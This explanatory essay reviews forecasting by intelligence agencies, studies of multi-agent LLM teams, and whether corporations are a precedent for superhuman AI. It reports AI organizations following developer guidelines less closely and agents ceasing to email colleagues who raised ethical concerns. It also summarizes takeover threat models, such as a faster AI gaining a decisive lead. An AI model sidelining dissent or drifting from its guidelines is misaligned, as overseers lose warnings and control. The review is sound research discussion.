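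Much of the gap may therefore come from how the organizers combined the forecasts rather than from who made them. Even a tie is a little embarrassing for the agencies, since the volunteers had no classified information. A tie could mean that classified information adds little on questions like these, or that few analysts traded on what they knew.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, came closer to testing whether agencies waste their own analysts' knowledge. They posted questions on the classified market that matched 99 forecasts from 41 official intelligence reports. The market was more accurate than the reports, which suggests that the agencies' staff collectively knew more than their official reports conveyed. However, the reports stated their forecasts in words, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities implied.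 Some of the reports' apparent errors may therefore be misinterpretations by those analysts. *Too soon to tell* (2019) argues that the market's superiority remains unproven.

Scoring analysts' forecasts could at least help agencies choose which dissenters to take seriously. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over the first two years of the forecasting tournament, which included 743 participants and 199 events. A manager with a few years of scores would know more about a dissenting analyst than Ze'ira's department knew about Keniezer.

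### A warning that was right

From late 2021, the American and British governments warned that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They shared intelligence with allies and published some of it. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

French and German intelligence doubted that Putin would launch a full invasion of Ukraine. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French analysts had thought Russia would lose too much by invading. Analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they assumed that Sadat wouldn't start a war he expected to lose. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Memories of the Iraq estimate had also made some allies reluctant to trust American warnings.

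American agencies were less accurate in predicting what would happen next. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days because they overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's willingness to fight. The State Department bureau that had dissented over Iraq's nuclear programme reportedly expected much stronger resistance, partly because it had studied opinion polls of Ukrainians.

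## Do teams of AI agents beat their best agent?

Researchers can compare a team of AI agents directly with its best member. They can give the same task to the team and to each member alone, erase all memory of it, and repeat the test. Nobody can do this with a historical case like October 1973, by rerunning it with Israel's best analyst in charge instead of the whole agency. Researchers can also build a team from copies of one model, so that no member is more capable than the others and any gain must come from working together or from the extra attempts.

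The AI agents in these teams are language models that work through a task in steps, often using tools such as web search.

### Teams of different models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested teams of four different models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with 100 questions from each. Each model first answered alone. All four then discussed the question for four rounds and answered again, and the majority answer became the team's. The study measures how far a team fell short with

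relative synergy gap = (expert's score − team's score)/expert's score

A gap of zero means the team matched its expert. On the benchmarks, the gap ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. The expert here is whichever model got a given question right, not the model with the best overall record, so the expert's score is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right | Gap |
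|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% |

The teams did much better when compared with their best single model than under the stricter standard. On four of the five benchmarks, they scored within two points of that model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exception was MATH-500, where the best model scored 73.5% and two of its teammates scored below 40%. The stricter standard also counts lucky guesses. If four members guessed at random on a test with four options per question, at least one would be right 68% of the time.

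When the researchers told teams which model to trust on each question, the teams beat their best single model on four benchmarks. A real team couldn't get this help, because the researchers needed the correct answers to choose which model to name.

The study also tested whether teams fail to find their expert or fail to use the expert's knowledge. It measured the first failure as the difference in score between a team that doesn't know who the expert is and one that does, and the second as the difference between a team that knows and the expert working alone.

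In a survival exercise set on the Moon, one agent, the expert, received NASA's reasons for ranking each item. Working alone, the expert had an error of about 15 points. Teams had an error of 25.1 when they didn't know who the expert was and 25.4 when they did. Knowing didn't help, so the whole loss came from not using the expert's knowledge. Teams in which all four agents had NASA's reasons had an error of only 16.2, which suggests that discussion itself wasn't the problem. Agents tended to compromise between the expert's ranking and the others'. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and a teammate suggested moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Human groups, by contrast, tend to give more weight to a member they know is best.

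Finding the expert mattered more on the benchmarks. Naming the expert closed more than half of the gap on three of the five benchmarks. The survival exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, while the benchmark teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Weaker models may be worse at deferring to an expert, but the tasks also differed.

The small models fell further behind their expert as teams grew from two agents to eight. But team performance hardly dropped when the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. Compromising between members' views probably reduces the influence of bad advice as well as good.

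### Teamwork or extra computation?

Five agents that talk for two rounds run a model about ten times, so comparing them with one attempt by one agent isn't a fair test of teamwork. A nominal group of copies that vote without talking is a better comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, cites experiments by Choi and colleagues in which one agent averaged 67.0% and five agents that debated averaged 71.5%. A vote on the answers those five had given before the debate scored 74.7%. Across the audit, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they had no advantage over several separate attempts.

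Discussion can lower accuracy because agents with the right answer sometimes change their minds. Suppose each round corrects a share c of the agents who are wrong and misleads a share m of those who are right. If p is the share who are right beforehand, the round changes it by (1 − p)c − pm, which is negative whenever

p > c/(c + m)

If a round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, it helps until 75% of agents are right and hurts beyond that. Better agents therefore gain less from discussion. This model treats both rates as fixed, but in practice they probably depend on how many teammates are right.

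Studies that hold computation equal also tend to favour single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, unless the single agent had trouble using the text it was given. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic scored 73.9%, the same as a single agent, even when the team could use two to three times as much computation.

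### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In the main experiment, each team consisted of copies of one model. The first kind of team had a coordinator, the second had members who talked as equals, and the third had both. In the fourth, members worked separately and the system simply joined their answers.

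On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings. Teams whose members worked separately did 70.0% worse at making objects in the game Minecraft, and every other kind of team also did much worse. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it.

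Amdahl's law explains why extra agents couldn't speed up these steps. The teams did worse than one agent because their messages took up computation that a single agent could use for the task.

Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and single agents equal computation by allowing each team member fewer steps than a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the match as only approximate, and teams still took 11 to 44 turns on average, while a single agent took seven. If the teams used more computation, that could explain some of their gains but not their losses.

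The study reports that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Teams whose members worked separately failed 63% of tasks, coordinated teams 54% and single agents 53%. A coordinator seems to catch mistakes, but the benefit is much smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

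Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This could be partly because agents talk one another out of right answers. The rule fitted 15 of 16 cases on two of the benchmarks. But on a set of office tasks, where single agents completed 63%, teams of equals still did 5.6% better. The effect behind the rule was also not statistically significant after the analysis allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

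Their full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance in cases held back for testing. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of such cases but predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that wasn't in its training data.

### Ten agents or a hundred?

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model, which took turns in a discussion. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, accuracy rose and then fell as the team grew. Smaller models gained nothing from teammates. A bigger team also gives each agent more to read, so the researchers used filler text to make every discussion equally long, and the pattern remained.

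In that test, accuracy on abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so eight agents got only four fewer answers right out of 51 than four agents did.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI teams can achieve process gains. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 hard tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips or writing a computer-checked proof. Software scored every attempt, so a good solution was easy to recognize. Each team had ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from 2026. The copies had no manager or assigned roles, but they could post their findings on a shared forum.

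On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team scored higher than the best of ten copies working separately. Human groups seldom beat a nominal group of the same size in this way. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, the average agent scored 52.1, the best of ten separate agents 69.1 and the average team 79.0. Adding a second agent to this task helped much more than giving one agent extra time. Single agents averaged 52.0 with six hours and 52.7 with 12, while two agents that worked together for six hours, using the same 12 agent-hours, gained about five points.

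Bigger teams weren't always better. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result counting, scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N separate attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Teamwork raises μ, and separate attempts raise N. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from the second term. Ten teams of ten benefit from both. On the proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

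Teams can also be a cheap substitute for a better model. Teams of the small model scored higher on four of eight tasks than five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, at the same price. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway and D'souza, 2026) also found that teams beat single agents on long programming tasks, but the teams cost three to seven times as much, so the result doesn't show what a single agent could have done with the same money.

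### AI organizations with specialized roles

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams organized more like firms in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten consulting tasks, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal, for example on how a regional bank could raise its profits. In two software tasks, a project manager agent divided the work among programmer agents. With Claude Opus 4.1, these organizations scored higher on business goals than a single agent but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less closely.

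Two problems weaken this as evidence that the teams were more capable. The researchers gave the single programmer more steps and asked the single consultant to simulate a discussion among colleagues, but neither change ensures that a single agent used as much computation as a team. Single agents also refused some of the consulting tasks, which lowered their business scores, so part of the gap came from refusals rather than lower ability.

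The advantage also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the organizations' lead on the consulting tasks shrank from 0.55 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini generally did at least as well alone as in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

### Which human limits reappear?

The need to coordinate clearly holds teams of AI agents back. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns to do work that takes one agent seven, although they tested no team larger than nine. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, teams did worse when a manager was added to assign the work.

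AI teams also lose warnings and correct answers in ways that human organizations do. In the consulting firms that Shen et al. built, agents stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical concerns, much as intelligence managers disregarded officers who expected war. Li et al. cite a study by Shehata and Li in which agents went along with the group even when their own reasoning had reached the right answer.

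An expert AI agent can be copied, so a tax firm with one such expert and 20 juniors could become a firm with 21 experts if it could afford to run them. But copies with the same information are likely to make many of the same mistakes, like jurors who have all read the same misleading article. Using different models doesn't reliably solve this. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, coordinated teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model.

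Shared memory could remove more of the coordination overhead. Agents on a forum can all post at once and read everything later, instead of waiting for one another to speak as people in a group do. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) went further and replaced three kinds of team with a single agent that performed each role in turn. The single agent's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the teams', and it processed 54% less text. This works only if the team members use the same model, have no private information and don't need to make independent attempts. Human colleagues can't merge like this because each knows things the others don't.

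Training might make agents better at deferring to an expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* suggests that agents compromise too much because developers train them to be agreeable, but the study didn't compare them with models that lack this training. Just telling agents to copy the expert exactly helped only partly, reducing the error on the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

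It is also unclear how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain from teamwork. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol only as a single agent. Their teams of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is stronger than their small model, still did much better than a single agent on hard tasks, but little better on tasks one agent could already do well.

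## Were firms and states ever superhuman optimizers, and are they a fair precedent for superhuman AI?

Some writers argue that organizations are already a kind of AI. If so, people have lived with superhuman AI for centuries, and the history of firms and states is a guide to how future AI systems will behave.

### Corporations as old, slow AI

In December 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that AI had arrived long before computers, in the form of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He said companies are artificial, but the law treats them as persons. They pursue goals, and they replace employees much as a body replaces its cells.

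Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made a similar comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and pursues that goal at everyone else's expense. Chiang replied that machines without remorse or insight already exist and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*).

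The political theorist David Runciman extended the claim to states in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. Runciman argues that people began handing decisions to states and corporations centuries ago, and that these artificial agents are far more powerful and live much longer than any human. He calls this the First Singularity, after the term for a future moment when machines surpass human intelligence.

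These claims are only partly about capability. Chiang mainly argues that companies are single-minded, but a company can pursue profit single-mindedly and still do it badly. Runciman emphasizes power and durability. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. That is a poor record for a superhuman optimizer that must survive to reach its goals, although some companies disappear because their owners sell them at a profit.

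### Grace's argument from corporations

Grace used the comparison in 2022 to challenge the usual case for expecting a catastrophe from AI. She reduces that case to three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably conflict badly with what people want.
3. Such systems would therefore take control of the future, either quickly, through inventions and schemes that people couldn't match, or gradually, by gathering money and influence.

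Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the argument works almost as well. Corporations have goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and large corporations can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. But few people expect corporations to destroy humanity, so the argument seems to prove too much.

She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She says the argument about AI then needs to mention these features, so that it applies to AI and not to companies.

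Aside from what companies want, Grace's comparison depends on whether they are superhuman in the same sense as the AI. She defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A company meets that definition on some tasks but not others.

### Can a company have a mind of its own?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can have goals and beliefs. On their account, an agent represents the world, has aims and acts on both. A group can do this, but not by simply adopting the majority's view on every question. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if demand is strong and the factory can make enough of it.

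| | Is demand strong? | Can the factory make enough? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members and all questions alike and settles each question only by the members' opinions on it.

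The board could instead vote on the first two questions and deduce the third. It would then launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. This difference between the company's view and the majority's is a good reason to treat the company as an agent in its own right.

The procedure can also make the company more accurate. If each director independently has a 70% chance of being right about each of the first two questions, a single director will get both right 49% of the time, while a majority vote on each question will get both right 61% of the time. But a fourth person with an 80% chance of being right on each question would get both right 64% of the time. So a group can be a genuine agent and still be less capable than one good adviser.

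### Arbital's tests

The most detailed assessment of companies' abilities is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It divides superintelligence into separate abilities and examines which of them companies have.

Arbital considers companies strongly superhuman on tasks that divide well among many people, such as designing an airliner. On tasks that don't divide well, companies range from worse than a typical human to about as good as the best human. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could choose its strongest player, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that person alone, so it would lose to the world champion.

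In 2016 Google DeepMind became better at Go than any human by building AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Organizations are good at building tools, so when a task can't be divided among people, they can sometimes divide the work of building a tool that does it. Arbital's conclusion therefore applies only to companies that have to rely on their employees' own thinking. Once a program like AlphaGo exists, one person with a copy can play as well as the company that made it.

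Arbital says that companies have no basic speed advantage over the people who work in them. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

The page also applies two stricter tests. A company is epistemically efficient if no human observer can predictably improve on its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if no human observer can predictably improve on its strategies, given its goal. The best chess programs are instrumentally efficient compared with humans. If one makes a move that looks like a mistake, a spectator should assume they have missed the reason it is good.

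Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. It also says that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic skill into an efficient whole, the way prediction markets try to combine forecasts.

The word "predictably" rules out hindsight, so explaining afterwards why a product failed shows very little. But a critic who can say beforehand which products will fail, and is right more often than the company, has shown that the company isn't epistemically efficient.

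A company can fail both tests and still be superhuman in some ways, since someone who can improve one of a supermarket chain's decisions couldn't necessarily run the chain. But the tests help decide whether companies are superhuman optimizers, because outsiders shouldn't be able to find easy improvements to a system that finds better means to its ends than any human could.

### Do firms miss profits that outsiders can see?

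Arbital mostly asserts that companies fail these tests, but economists have collected evidence. In 2019 Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow published a study of prices at American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though the stores' customers and competitors differed widely.

Economic theory suggests that this wastes money. If an item costs the store c, and each 1% rise in price reduces sales by about e%, then the most profitable price is

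p = ce/(e − 1)

as long as e is constant and greater than 1. Suppose an item costs $1. The best price is then $2 in a store where e is 2, and $1.50 in a store where customers are more sensitive to price and e is 3. If each store would sell 1,000 items at $1.75, a chain that charges $1.75 in both will make $1,500. By charging the best price in each store, it would make about $1,560, or 4% more.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year by not setting the best price for each store. People in the industry often blamed managers' inertia or the risk to the brand's image. If customers would resent different prices at different stores, some of that profit isn't available. Even so, two economists with sales data found a promising change that most chains weren't making.

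An experiment in India gives stronger evidence because it tested the changes. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues arranged for consultants to give free advice to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. The consultants recommended standard practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. The researchers reported in 2013 that productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and estimated that annual profits rose by more than $300,000 per plant. Many owners hadn't heard of these practices or hadn't believed they would help.

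The experiment covered only 17 firms. The consultants also worked for a large firm themselves, so this wasn't one person outthinking an organization. But factory managers elsewhere had used the same practices for decades, and one experienced manager could probably have recommended most of them. When the researchers returned nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the adopted practices, but they were still better managed than the plants that hadn't received the advice.

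Competition doesn't seem to eliminate such differences quickly, even in rich countries. Chad Syverson reported in 2004 that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Differences in prices and equipment quality may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

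As for epistemic efficiency, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American chief financial officers to forecast stock market returns by giving ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The researchers reported in 2013 that the return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Anyone who knew this could have improved the forecasts by widening the ranges. These were personal forecasts, and a company might be more careful with an official one, but prediction markets at Google and Ford also beat the companies' own experts.

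### Do states or markets do better?

States miss easy improvements too. In a study published in 2017, Michael Hallsworth and his colleagues tested reminder letters that the British tax authority sent to more than 200,000 people who were late in paying. Adding a short message, for instance that nine out of ten people paid their tax on time, brought in more money at no extra cost. To its credit, the government allowed the experiment, but it could have tried such a message decades earlier.

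Financial markets come closer to epistemic efficiency. In 1968 Michael Jensen examined the performance of 115 American mutual funds from 1945 to 1964. On average, their managers did not predict share prices well enough to beat buying and holding shares, and he found little evidence that any individual fund did better than chance would explain.

Investors also seem to notice some of the mistakes companies make. According to Arbital, share prices often fall after a company does something stupid. Shareholders of American companies lost $240 billion when their companies announced acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, according to a 2005 study by Sara Moeller and her colleagues. Some of this loss may not have been a judgement on the acquisitions, because an announcement can also make investors think the buyer's shares were overpriced.

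Even markets make mistakes that an amateur can see. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, who would get about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm shares ended the first day at $95, so each 3Com share entitled its owner to about $143 worth of Palm, plus a stake in 3Com's other businesses. Yet a 3Com share cost only $82. Few people could profit from the mistake by betting against Palm, because its shares were hard to borrow.

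Instrumental efficiency is harder to apply to a market because a market has no strategy of its own. It produces prices, which firms and individuals use to pursue different goals.

### Is power what matters?

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that we should judge an organization only on the skills it needs for its goals. The post is a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the risks of advanced AI. He thought organizations weren't superhuman because they usually aren't the best at skills such as composing music or proving theorems.

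The post argues that an oil company doesn't need to compose music. It also points out that companies can buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research, so the size of the human brain doesn't strictly limit them. The first point is a good objection to using chess or Go as the test, but a weaker answer to the evidence on pricing and factory management, since companies need those skills to make money.

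Perhaps organizations should be compared with AI on power instead of skill. One commenter on the post noted that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns and "rule the world anyway".

Grace makes a related point by comparing Alice, an imaginary Stone Age genius, with Bob, an imaginary average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he benefits from earlier people's knowledge and from the many people who now work together. An AI only somewhat more intelligent than one human therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. Grace also notes that even the brilliant John von Neumann couldn't complete the Manhattan Project in an afternoon when he joined it.

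The English East India Company is an extreme example of how much power a company can gain without superhuman skill. In 1772 it ran so short of money that it had to ask the British government for help, and it received a loan of £1.4 million. Yet by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men. It owed its conquests more to soldiers, credit and local allies than to plans no human could have matched. The British government gradually tightened its control of the company and took over its territories in 1858.

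States are an even better example, since they are larger than companies and control armies and nuclear weapons. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that an AI run by a government would be more dangerous than one run by a company, partly because governments make their own laws. The history of firms and states is relevant to AI because it shows what a system with human-level judgement and enormous resources can do, and how other organizations can restrain it.

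### Replies to the comparison

Replying to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that corporations and future AI are both non-human optimizers and will be alike in some ways. But he objects to treating the resemblance as evidence that fears of AI are absurd, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant.

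A commenter objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not about whether AI is dangerous. Whether or not the commenter is right, Alexander's reply doesn't answer Grace. She claims that an argument that leads to a false conclusion about companies needs repair before anyone relies on it for AI, not that AI must be safe because companies are.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to her in 2022. They argued that companies have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each employs only a small share of humanity, its members have partly different goals, and coordinating them takes a lot of effort. AI developers, they argued, will keep building more capable systems until one could overpower everybody.

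This names a difference, as Grace demanded, but it also changes the argument. The danger now follows from AI continuing to improve past the point where organizations stop, rather than from AI being superhuman, which companies arguably are on some tasks. Control loss and coordination costs are good reasons to think that organizations do stop improving, but the claim that AI will go much further needs separate evidence. The level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous may also rise, because people can use other AI systems to defend themselves.

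Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained in 2018 why organizations might stop getting much smarter as they add people. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a company always picks the best idea its employees suggest. With 100 employees, the best idea will average about 150, and with 1,000, about 165. Even if the company employed all eight billion people on Earth, its best idea would average only about 228.

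In practice the company would do worse, because its managers also have to recognize the best idea. Miles's example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing it. If a company employed 10,000 professionals who each had that chance independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would suggest the move, but the others would probably talk that person out of it.

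A reader of AISafety.info's article suggested that a sufficiently clever organization could overcome such limits by having many ordinary minds emulate a greater one. This is possible in principle, since people could do an AI program's calculations by hand. But a language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its output) needs roughly 27 billion multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At one multiplication per person per minute, 56 million people would need an eight-hour day to produce one word. The organization would have the program's depth of insight but would be far too slow to use it.

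Another difference, according to Arbital, is that companies compete with organizations of about the same intelligence and speed. Governments and rival companies would stop a company from taking over the world, which is partly why none has. This is a useful precedent for a world with many AI systems of similar ability, but not for one where a single system is far ahead. Arbital argues that speed could create such a lead. If the second-best AI project is two months behind, and the leading system starts to think 1,000 times faster than a human, it can do 167 years' worth of thinking before its rival catches up.

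Stross also seems to accept that speed matters. He says the law sometimes fails to restrain corporations and works even less well against "true AIs", which evolve too fast for it.

### A large workforce or a deeper mind?

How good a precedent firms and states are depends on the kind of AI. A system made up of a million copies of a competent engineer would resemble a very large company. It could do an enormous amount of work, but it would have to coordinate that work, and it would get stuck on any step that was too hard for one engineer. Its owner could also copy the best worker and let all the copies share what they learned, which no company can do. The history of organizations would still be a fairly good guide to which tasks the system could do.

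That history is a much weaker guide to AI that thinks more deeply or faster than any human, because no company or state has ever had an employee who could do that. For example, someone who thought as well as Andrew Wiles but ten times faster could have finished his seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem in about eight months.

A language model can write a page of computer code in seconds, which no person or organization can do, so the comparison with slow corporations already fails on short tasks. But on longer and harder problems, some of the best results have come from methods that look more like a workforce.

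In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, software scores each new version, and the models then try to improve the best versions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

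AlphaEvolve surpassed all published human results on some of these problems by making many attempts and keeping the best. This method requires a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. A company choosing a strategy has no such test, so the method would help it much less.

When teams of small AI models competed with a much stronger model at the same price, they won on only half of the tasks, so greater numbers made up for lower individual ability only some of the time.

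Mathematical proofs could help distinguish the two kinds of AI. If a system finds a proof by running thousands of attempts through a proof checker, it works somewhat like a large research organization, only faster and more cheaply. If it uses one long chain of reasoning to solve a problem that has defeated every specialist, it has a depth of insight that no organization could get by hiring more people.
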